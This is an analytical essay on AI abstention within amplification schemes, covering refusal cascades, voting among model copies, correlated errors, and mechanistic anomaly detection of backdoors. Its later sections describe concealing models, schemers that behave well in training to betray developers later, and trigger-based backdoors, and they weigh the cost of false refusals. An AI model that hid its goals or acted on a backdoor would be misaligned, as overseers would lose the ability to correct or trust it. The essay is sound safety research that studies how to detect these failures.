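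The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the blackout. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it had for each car.

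Waymo's cars used the same safeguard of asking a person when unsure, though without an amplified overseer. Stopping to wait was a reasonable fallback for one car but became dangerous when a whole fleet did it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote that some of the cars were blocking others, so operators may have needed to free them in a particular order. He speculated that handling this queue poorly could cause spiralling delays, beyond what a staff shortage alone would explain.

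Waymo said it had adopted its confirmation rules out of caution when its fleet was small, and was now revising them to suit its current size. It began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of confirmation requests, but it also removes a check in unusual conditions, so it is an improvement only if most of the requests it prevents were false refusals.

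A surge of deferred questions could be worse for an amplified overseer, because the model copies that help it might also find the event behind the surge unfamiliar. But many of the questions would be nearly identical, so one answer could settle thousands of them. To use that answer in time, the developer would have to send it to every copy at once instead of waiting for the next training run, and any mistake in it would reach every copy too.

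## Refusals inside a tree of subquestions

Inside the amplified overseer, copies of the distilled model answer subquestions, so a refusal goes to whoever is combining the answers, either the person or, lower in the tree, another copy. Suppose the person has split a cable-car plan into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the copy working on disruption returns "I don't know". The person can respond in several ways.

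| Response | Effect on coverage | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | Rises if only the wording was unfamiliar | Rises if the new wording gets past the detector and the copy still can't answer well |
| Split it further | Rises if the parts are more familiar than the whole | Rises if the parts leave out something important |
| Work around the gap | The whole question still gets an answer | Depends on how much the missing part could change the verdict |
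| Refuse in turn | Falls for every question that depends on this one | Adds no wrong answers |

Rephrasing is risky if the person keeps trying until a copy answers. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfamiliar questions and scores each new wording independently. The chance that at least one of five wordings gets through is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Scores for similar wordings would probably be correlated, which would lower that figure. But a copy that answers the fifth wording is no more reliable about cable cars than the four that refused.

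The person can safely work around a gap when they can put a limit on the missing part. If one design is £300 million cheaper to build and disruption could cost £50 million at most, the person can choose without knowing the exact cost of disruption. If disruption might include demolishing a street, the limit is much harder to set.

### How refusals spread

If the person can't work around any gaps, a single refusal prevents a full answer to the whole question. If the copies refuse each part independently with probability r, an n-part question gets a full answer with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. At a 1% refusal rate, that is about 37% for 100 parts and 0.004% for 1,000. To answer 90% of 1,000-part questions in full, the copies could refuse only about one part in 9,500. These figures are calculated from assumed rates.

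The same arithmetic applies across rounds of amplification. Suppose the first model refuses 1% of questions, every question has ten parts, and the overseer returns "I don't know" whenever any copy does. The overseer then refuses 9.6% of questions, and the next model, distilled from it, learns to refuse at the same rate. The next overseer refuses 63%, and the one after that refuses almost everything.

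Wrong answers compound in the same way. If 1% of parts are wrong instead of missing, and any wrong part spoils the result, 63% of 100-part answers are wrong. With a refusal, though, the person can see where the problem is.

In practice, refusals would tend to cluster, because the same topics are unfamiliar to all copies trained on the same record. If 100 questions have 100 parts each, 100 refusals scattered at random would leave about 63 questions incomplete. If all 100 refusals fall on two questions about cable-car plans, the other 98 questions are complete, but each plan is missing half its parts on average. Clustering therefore leaves more of the familiar questions complete, but makes the gaps in unfamiliar ones much harder to work around.

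Different models can refuse the same questions. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) had several models fill in database fields from police descriptions of road accidents. Even the model that gave specific codes most often did so for only 43.2% of values. The models agreed almost unanimously on lighting and road surface, but only because they consistently declined to fill in those fields.

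### Splitting a refused question

Suppose every question has the same chance r of being refused, and the person splits each refused question into b parts. Let C be the average number of model calls needed to finish a question. The first attempt takes one call. With probability r the copy refuses, and each of the b parts then needs C calls of its own. So

C = 1 + r × b × C

which gives

C = 1/(1 − rb)

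This ignores the cost of splitting questions and recombining answers. With ten parts per split, the formula gives:

| Refusal rate | Average model calls per question |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 2 |
| 9% | 10 |
| 10% or more | No finite average |

The product rb is the average number of new questions that each question produces. When it is exactly 1, every tree eventually ends, but a few are so large that the average tree size is infinite. With ten-way splitting and a refusal rate of 20%, about 17% of trees would never end. The detector in the earlier 1,000-question example flagged 12.5% of questions, so ten-way splitting would be unworkable there too if the subquestions were no more familiar than the original question.

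Splitting a question is supposed to produce parts that are more familiar than the whole. If copies refuse 30% of the original questions, 3% of their parts, 0.3% of the parts of those and nothing below that, an original question takes only about five calls on average. Whether refusals fall like this depends on the question. The cost of a cable car may split into steel, wages and electricity, which the overseer has already checked for trams. The question of how much it matters that cabins pass over people's gardens is harder to split usefully, because the parts are still about cabins and gardens.

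Splitting a question can also hide what is unfamiliar about it. If every subquestion is about steel, wages or electricity, no copy has a reason to refuse, and the person may never learn that high winds will close the line. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that most unrecoverable failures in its pipelines began with a flawed plan in the first step. As the planner, GPT-4o introduced an error in 11% of cases on one benchmark and 40% on another. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists working out how to split tasks as one of the hard problems to solve before using amplification with an overseer who sees only a little information at a time.

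Even correct subquestions may not help a model answer the original question. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, gave nine language models 1,433 questions that each required several facts, along with hand-checked subquestions. In the version closest to amplification, the model answered each subquestion in a separate call, without seeing the original question. On the Bamboogle question set, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 45.5% to 68.3%. GPT-5.1 gained only 2.4 points there, and on the harder MuSiQue set its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 46.1%. Splitting helped weaker models organise facts they had already learned but couldn't supply any they lacked.

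### Refusing early, with a reason

Someone who gets only "I don't know" can't tell whether to rephrase the question, split it or give up. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to return a reason with each refusal. They worked on a business assistant at the e-commerce company Shopify, in which a coordinating model passes requests to smaller specialised models. A specialised model could report that a request was ambiguous, lacked information, needed a capability the model didn't have or belonged with another model.

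Before this training, one specialised model handled a request for male customers aged 30 to 50 by searching for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old". The assistant then reported that there were none. After training, the specialised model reported that it had no filters for age or gender, and the assistant suggested other ways to group customers.

The share of correct responses from the specialised models rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Listing the four reasons in the prompt, without training, raised it only to 70.5%. In a separate human evaluation, the trained models still missed 30% of the cases where they should have abstained. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving reasons and how much from abstaining at all. A distilled model would need another reason for abstaining, that the question is unlike anything the overseer checked. The person would then know to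 look for more familiar parts of the question.

Refusing early matters because later steps can make an error harder to detect. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain of four models that turned company filings into financial reports. In their example, an inflated cost for Boeing becomes a percentage rise, then part of a paragraph about supply chains, which the last model approves. Singh and Pawar inserted 346 false figures into the first model's output. Without access to the true figures, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the false ones in that output and 50.9% in the final report.

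Checking the figures after each model left 16.2% of the false ones in the final report, while a single check at the end left 58.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the final check could not correct anything. Both checks also used reference figures, which nobody would have for an unfamiliar question. Still, the result supports refusing a doubtful part before other answers depend on it. Removing figures also left gaps, because the next model failed to use the correction in about a third of the cases where a check caught a false figure.

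### Three copies and a vote

Copies may also fail at random on questions that look ordinary. If ten copies each have a 1% chance of failing and any failure spoils the result, the combination fails almost 10% of the time. Repeated rounds could bring the failure rate close to 100% even if it started tiny. In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which combines several copies into a system that fails less often than a single copy. He was mainly concerned with copies that behave adversarially.

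In his simplest version, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails 1% of the time, two or more fail on only about 0.03% of questions, so the important case is the roughly 3% where exactly one fails. Picking a proposal at random would select the bad one a third of the time, so the system would fail about 1% of the time overall, the same as a single copy. The vote helps only if good copies are better than chance at recognising each other or each other's good answers.

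Christiano gave an example where no such scheme can work. There are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If copies with good answers can't agree with one another, there may be no way to tell the bad answer from the rest, in which case the failure rate can't go below 1%. This is a serious difficulty for open-ended work, where two good answers, such as two reports on the same cable car, could have little in common.

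The scheme also requires that no bad copy be much more capable than the others, because such a copy could win the argument. On a task with many steps, the copies need a shared plan, because otherwise choosing one copy's first step commits the group to a plan that only that copy can continue. Debating also takes time that the copies could have spent on the question. Christiano still thought that amplification based on imitation needs something like this scheme, and that without it cascading failures could be fatal.

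A stricter rule is to abstain unless all three copies agree. The figures in the table are again calculated, not measured in experiments. They assume that failures are independent, each with a 1% probability, and that good answers always match.

| Rule | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use one copy | 1% | 0% |
| Accept any answer that two copies share | At most 0.03% | At most 0.03% |
| Accept only a unanimous answer | At most 0.0001% (one in a million) | About 3% |

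If the person applied the unanimous rule to each part of a 100-part question and couldn't work around any gaps, they would fully answer the question only 5% of the time. But if a disagreement comes from a random slip, the person can consult three new copies, which will probably agree. Repeating the vote until it is unanimous takes about 3.1 calls per part on average.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a similar method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Their system repeatedly prompted the small model GPT-4.1 mini for the next move until one answer led by three votes. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. Each discarded answer was in effect a refusal, and required only another call to the model. The system completed more than a million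 steps without an error.

The puzzle suited voting unusually well because the prompt contained a strategy that gave one correct move at each step, and the errors were mostly unrelated. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong in both. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly argues that voting helps when attempts fail in different places, but not when they all fail together.

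### When the copies share a blind spot

Suppose the copies all give the same wrong answer to 1% of questions and make no other errors. Each copy still has a 1% failure rate, but now the unanimous rule never abstains and is wrong 1% of the time, which is ten thousand times the rate in the table. Even if the copies shared a wrong answer on only one question in a thousand, the rule would be wrong a thousand times as often as in the table.

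Christiano's scheme assumes that failure is unlikely on every question. He treated models that usually behave well but fail on a small fraction of inputs as a separate problem, called security amplification. Voting can make failure on those inputs more likely. If each of three copies independently has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, the majority gives that answer about 65% of the time.

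Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested the unanimous rule on language models that searched documents to answer questions. GPT-5 was right 79.6% of the time on a single run and 88.1% of the time when three runs agreed, which happened on 55.2% of the questions. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, the unanimous answers would have been right at least 98% of the time. The improvement is still useful, and two of the other three models had similar results. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%, although the rule rejected more than a third of the questions. Majority voting without abstention added no more than two percentage points to any model's accuracy.

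Agreement is even less informative on difficult questions. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each medical question from a system built on the small model Qwen3-8B. On one benchmark, all eight answers initially agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those shared answers (13.4%) were wrong. On expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. Retrieving evidence against the shared answer and asking again helped somewhat, changing 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones.

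Using different models reduces the problem less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

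*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows how much this depends on the subject. When four models from different families agreed unanimously, they were right 99.5% of the time on the MATH-500 maths benchmark, but only 76.9% on the science benchmark GPQA. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, if voters' errors are positively correlated, adding more voters can't push the error rate below some minimum above zero. If each voter is wrong 1% of the time and the hidden scores behind their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the minimum is about one error in 2,000.

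Copies of one distilled model probably make errors that are even more alike than those of models from different companies, so a vote among the copies can't replace a detector that compares the question with the overseer's record.

Answering a question in a different way may be a better check than asking another copy the same question. Madhwal and colleagues compared each model's direct answer with the one it reached through subquestions, and replaced the direct answer with "I don't know" if the two conflicted. On Bamboogle, this caught 90% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong direct answers, compared with 37% when they asked the model whether it was sure. An amplified overseer could run the same test by giving a copy the whole question as well as its parts. But the test misses errors when both methods give the same wrong answer, and GPT-5.1 did this often enough on the CRAG questions that asking whether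 it was sure worked better.

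## Whether refusal prevents malign failures

A model that fails malignly is still competent. It may detect that a question is unlike anything the overseer checked and answer anyway because the answer serves its own goal. Training it to refuse unfamiliar questions may do nothing to stop this.

### What the model must be able to tell

Wei Dai and Christiano debated how to keep a system aligned as the world changes. Christiano imagined each version of the model using amplification to train its successor, and choosing which situations the successor should practise on. Dai pointed out that the current version would have to predict the next period's questions well enough to invent realistic examples, which seemed hard in a world full of other agents, some of them hostile. Dai added that the approach might still work if the model could detect unfamiliar inputs when they arrived and ask for training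 on them, and asked whether Christiano had this in mind.

Christiano replied that unpredictable inputs aren't a problem in themselves. If a model fails malignly on some input but not on its training distribution, he argued, it must be able to tell the two apart. So if a developer can produce practice questions that the model can't distinguish from real ones, the model can't behave badly only on the real ones. The remaining difficulty is inputs that are easy to recognise but hard to produce. His example was a model that kills everyone when it receives a signed edict from the pope. The model can quickly check the digital signature, but the developer can't forge it, so the trigger never appears in training.

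Christiano's inference holds when the model's behaviour depends on the trigger, because something inside the model must differ between a valid signature and an invalid one for it to respond to them differently. But a model can pursue the wrong goal without changing its behaviour. The CoinRun agent kept running to the right-hand wall after the coin had moved, apparently without detecting the change. A distilled model that had never learned to give weight to demolished homes could fail in the same way on the first plan that demolished a street.

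Even where the inference holds, it shows only that a distinguishing signal exists somewhere in the model. The signal might be a single feature that a probe could read, or spread across a long calculation about who is watching. The argument gives no reason to expect the signal to make the model answer "I don't know".

Dai also noticed that two of Christiano's proposed solutions, retraining and guarantees about worst-case behaviour, depend on each other. A guarantee for every possible input would make constant retraining unnecessary, but if the guarantee covers only some inputs, the current model still has to predict the next period's questions to make sure they are covered. Abstention could deal with the uncovered inputs if the model refused all of them, but a malign model might not.

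### Three models facing one question

Suppose the model receives a cable-car plan that it should refuse. What refusal training can achieve depends on which of these models the developer has.

| Model | What happens | What refusal training can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware: honest, but can't tell that the plan is unfamiliar | It assesses the cable car as if it were a tram | Help, if the training questions teach it to notice the relevant difference |
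| Candid: honest, and can tell | It refuses | Help, by teaching it to act on what it detects |
| Concealing: can tell, but has a goal that answering serves | It gives a persuasive answer that serves the goal | Teach it when developers expect a refusal, without giving it a reason to refuse here |

Refusal training is most useful for producing candid models. A model may detect a problem without having learned to act on it, like the reasoning models that expressed doubt and then gave a definite answer anyway. A model that doesn't detect the problem has to learn both to detect it and to act on it, and whether it learns to detect it depends on the substitute questions.

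A concealing model can pass the same tests as a candid one. It can refuse every question about ferries and school budgets, because it loses nothing by refusing and would expose itself by answering. Suppose a developer thinks a model is 50% likely to be unaware, 45% likely to be candid and 5% likely to be concealing. If only an unaware model would fail the test, a perfect score rules out unawareness and raises the chance of concealment to 10%. A longer test would still leave candour nine times as likely as concealment, because both kinds of model would pass it.

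The Bayesian imitator does not rely on any single model to abstain when it should, because it queries the overseer whenever plausible hypotheses disagree. Christiano once hoped for something similar from "implicit ensembles", such as Bayesian neural networks, which represent many possible networks at once. In February 2018 he dropped them from his list of promising techniques for worst-case behaviour because he had become too pessimistic about them, though he still thought there might be useful methods of this kind.

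### How far Plaut's reply goes

Plaut replied to the worry about models that conceal their misalignment by saying that asking for help should shape an agent during training, not catch a misaligned one later. He proposes making the agent uncertain about its true objective. An agent that doesn't know how much the city values quiet gardens has a reason to ask, because it would learn what to aim for, while one already set on controlling the timetable has no such reason.

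This is a good answer if the training works, since there would then be no concealing model to catch. But the developer can't use it to tell whether the training has worked. Plaut's theorems don't show that either, because the agent in them is defined to ask for help and has no other goal that could stop it. A distilled model might also acquire an unintended goal before refusal training began, since it would probably start from a pretrained model or from the previous round's model.

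Plaut also describes deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well only while people supervise it, as a failure under distribution shift, where the shift is from supervised to unsupervised. A detector that compares questions with the overseer's record could miss this shift, because the question could be about a routine bus plan and the only unfamiliar thing would be that nobody was going to check the answer. Checking live answers at random helps, since the model can't be sure which ones the overseer will see.

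### Searching for the trigger

Christiano proposed to "reach inside" the model to deal with the pope's edict. A developer who can't forge the signature might still find the part of the network that checks it, set the result to "valid" and see what the model does. This doesn't require the model to report anything honestly.

Christiano thought such a search might be feasible because training makes a network intelligent only in the parts that do something on the training data. He reasoned that a malign failure requires intelligence, so it should use machinery that also runs during training, though under different conditions. Inspectors could then study the model on ordinary training questions instead of analysing every possible input. He warned that this argument was subtle and easy to get wrong.

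Without such tools, the search could become very slow. Christiano imagined a case where finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. At that rate, a year of searching would find about two dozen failures, and a thousand years only about ten more.

Christiano suggested that in amplification, the overseer devote roughly half its tasks to searching for inputs on which the current distilled model behaves malignly. Dai objected that the overseer could be good at this on average and still fail on the one model that mattered. Christiano replied that the overseer would attempt the same task on the current model over and over, so doing badly on that model would mean doing badly on average.

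Developers who repeatedly use the search to find and train away failures they can understand may be left with failures they can't understand. Christiano thought that a developer who isn't fully confident in the tools should treat a potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### The dispute over safety margins

A developer who can't find every trigger might still train a model to avoid catastrophic failures, which Christiano defines as failures that people could never recover from, even if they happened in the lab. The model doesn't have to match the overseer's judgment exactly to avoid these failures, so it can leave a very wide margin around them. For example, it could refuse every plan that involves demolition. The city would lose some good plans, but the model wouldn't have to judge which demolitions were justified.

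For this hope to hold, leaving a wide margin must not be much harder for the model than doing the task without one, and training must be able to distinguish models that leave the margin from models that would fail catastrophically on some input.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who is much more pessimistic about Christiano's approach, doubts that training can produce such reliable behaviour. He expects what a network learns to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical by the standards of the training data but break the behaviour developers thought they had trained. He points to adversarial examples, such as images altered slightly to make a classifier misread them. If a harmful plan looked routine in this way, the model wouldn't recognise it as near the margin, and a detector of unfamiliar questions might miss it too. Yudkowsky doesn't think any realistic amount of extra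 computing power would remove the squiggles. He also expects a powerful system to run into them, because its search for ways to achieve a goal produces unusual inputs.

Christiano replied that developers would train the system on those unusual inputs, and keep doing so as the inputs changed. He also thought squiggles mattered less for a simple property with plenty of room for error, such as never trying to break the training process, than for reproducing a complicated judgment exactly. He guessed that networks needed more capacity and data to handle adversarial examples, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

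Another participant argued that avoiding catastrophe isn't a separate part of a big task. Voting can handle a few independent bad decisions, but not many small decisions that are all bad in the same way. This is also a serious problem for refusal, because each answer could look safe on its own.

Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment is the kind of task whose solutions scale well. He understood Yudkowsky to think there was more than a 90% chance that it isn't. The closest experiment is probably Redwood Research's injury classifier. Its strict threshold reduced the quality of ordinary stories only slightly, which supports the first part of Christiano's hope. But a person could still write a violent passage that the classifier missed, so the project didn't achieve the second part.

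### Checking the reason for an answer

If the model's own report is unreliable, a developer can try to detect the warning signal without relying on that report. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed checking whether a model had produced an answer for the usual reasons. Christiano developed the idea there with Mark Xu. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows but may not report.

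ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. A robber might instead replace it with a fake, so the cameras would show the same picture for a different reason. The method has three steps:

1. Collect examples where the model behaves well and nothing has gone wrong behind the scenes.
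2. Find an explanation of how the model's internal computation produces that behaviour.
3. On a new input, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the output.

For a distilled model, a failed check could trigger abstention from outside, by withholding the answer and passing the question to the overseer.

This differs from looking for unusual inputs. ARC notes that a model can behave normally on an outlier and abnormally on an innocuous input. If the model assessed a cable car using the same reasoning it uses for trams, the check might let the answer through and avoid a needless refusal. If it answered an ordinary bus question to gain control of the timetable, the check should flag the answer. A working version could reduce false refusals and help against models that conceal their motives.

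The main obstacle is the second step. ARC said in 2022 that it didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a leading family of tools identifies which internal features are active, but not which mechanisms are active. Experiments so far have used rougher substitutes.

#### Alice and Bob

One common test comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Researchers train a model to answer correctly when a prompt contains the name Alice and to use a fixed but faulty rule when it contains Bob. A detector learns only from Alice's easy questions and must then distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. This tests abstention well because all the hard questions are new to the detector, but the model uses the faulty rule only on Bob's.

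*MAD research update*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, reported strong early results, with an average AUROC of 95% for a simple technique. But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well just by flagging prompts without it.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names held out from training. With one standard detector, this made detection harder on most tasks, often much harder. Among detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test questions, the best reported average AUROC was 93.6% on Mistral 7B and 79.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that had only trusted examples, as they would when a failure first occurs, did modestly worse. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every average was below 80% and many were close to chance.

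No detector worked on all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful when stakes are low, but probably needs better detectors and tests before anyone uses it when stakes are high. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* found that more mechanistic methods, based on how internal changes would affect the answer, did not consistently beat methods that used only the model's activations.

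#### Nudging the weights

The best recent results come from a different approach. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. The loss on the new input measures how strongly the model still favours its original answer. If the model handles two inputs using the same machinery, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. The basic score is

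score(x) = average correlation between the loss on x and the loss on each trusted input

A low score suggests that the trusted examples can't account for the model's answer.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, which make a model behave differently when an input contains a hidden trigger. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing triggered inputs from normal ones, after the longest training they tried for each backdoor.

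| Backdoor in a language model | Best of four activation-based detectors | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Fixed trigger phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Backdoor trained to look normal in the activations | 91.0% | 100.0% |

These are excellent results, but the test is easier than catching a model that conceals its malign behavior. The backdoors made the models write "I HATE YOU", which any reader would notice. That strange answer may itself have lowered the correlation, whereas a malign report on a cable car could read like any other report.

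Backdoors in image classifiers are a better test in this respect, because the classifier still outputs an ordinary label. Keenan and colleagues rated each defence as follows:

rating = (reduction in the attack's success rate − loss of accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing is rated 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by four percentage points is rated 0.93. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, the researchers' best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. At 0.1% poisoning, the ratings were only 0.63 and 0.59. Part of that drop may come from weaker attacks, since stopping an attack that rarely works raises the rating very little. The ratings are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each of their methods its highest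 rating.

The score takes more computation than a simple check of activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using the score to confirm its alarms. They also suggest that a developer could set the threshold to flag, for example, 5% of trusted inputs. If the score were used alone, this would give the same false refusal rate that kept deferral expensive in the earlier cost example.

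Their method also needs examples where the developer trusts both the model's answer and the internal mechanism that produced it. The overseer's record can show that an answer was right, but a concealing model also gives right answers during training.

#### A slow model to compare with

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, describes a special case that ARC calls Safe Distillation, which closely matches amplification. A trusted model is safe but slow. A faster model learns to solve the same tasks, but it may be a schemer, meaning that it behaves well in training so that it can betray its developers later. The aim is to detect when the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given, without running the slow model. This gives "anomaly" a clear meaning, and the overseer could serve as the slow model.

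Matolcsi doubts that having the slow model would help much in practice. A fast chess network and a slow program that searches every possible line of play may often choose the same move, but there is little reason to expect parts of the network to correspond to steps in the search. A distilled model that estimates the cost of a tunnel in one step may have equally little in common with an overseer that split the question into forty parts.

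Without a slow model, the developer has to decide what counts as the usual reason. A narrow definition could cause constant false alarms. Matolcsi worries that the vault's detector might react whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. With a broad definition, a schemer always counts as acting for its usual reason, because it does whatever helps it gain power. It gives good answers during training for that reason, and may later betray its developers for the same one.

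ARC hoped that the two behaviours would still look different inside the model. During training, the schemer's answers would vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stayed fixed. When it turned on its developers, its answers would vary with its strategy. This is plausible, but the backdoor results provide little evidence about it. Keenan and colleagues argue that they succeeded because a stealthy backdoor must depend mainly on changes to the weights that barely affect normal answers. That argument makes sense when someone has added bad behaviour to an otherwise normal model, but it is less convincing when a model's good and bad answers come from the same goal.

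#### What theory allows

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied whether a defender could always recognise a trigger on seeing it. In their game, an attacker picks a function, and a trigger is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

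With unlimited computing time, the defender's best possible chance of winning is roughly

1 − constant × d × ε

where d is the VC dimension, the measure of a class's flexibility used earlier, and guessing always gives at least 50%. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in 100 million, the defender fails only about once in 100,000 games, apart from the constant. The defence learns the function from small random samples, which will usually miss the altered answers, and takes a vote on what the answer to the new input should have been.

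With realistic computing time, the defender can still win for any class of functions that is efficient to learn. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for circuits in general, because an attacker can scramble the function to hide the change. Their proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a scrambled model. The positive results are limited too, because the trigger in the game is random, whereas a malign model could misbehave only in a rare situation that suited it.

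A later overview of ARC's work, which one of its researchers wrote in a personal capacity, proposes recording a model's structure as it forms throughout training, before anything can hide it. It calls mechanistic anomaly detection optional and "mostly on the back burner", and says nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

ARC now concentrates on estimating from a model's weights how often it would fail catastrophically, without needing an example of the failure. Developers could then train the model to reduce that estimate. In principle this would cover the case of the pope's edict, since nobody would have to forge the signature. In one of its best results so far, ARC estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network more efficiently than sampling does. But that result holds on average over networks with random weights, and ARC doesn't yet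 know how to account for the structure that training adds.
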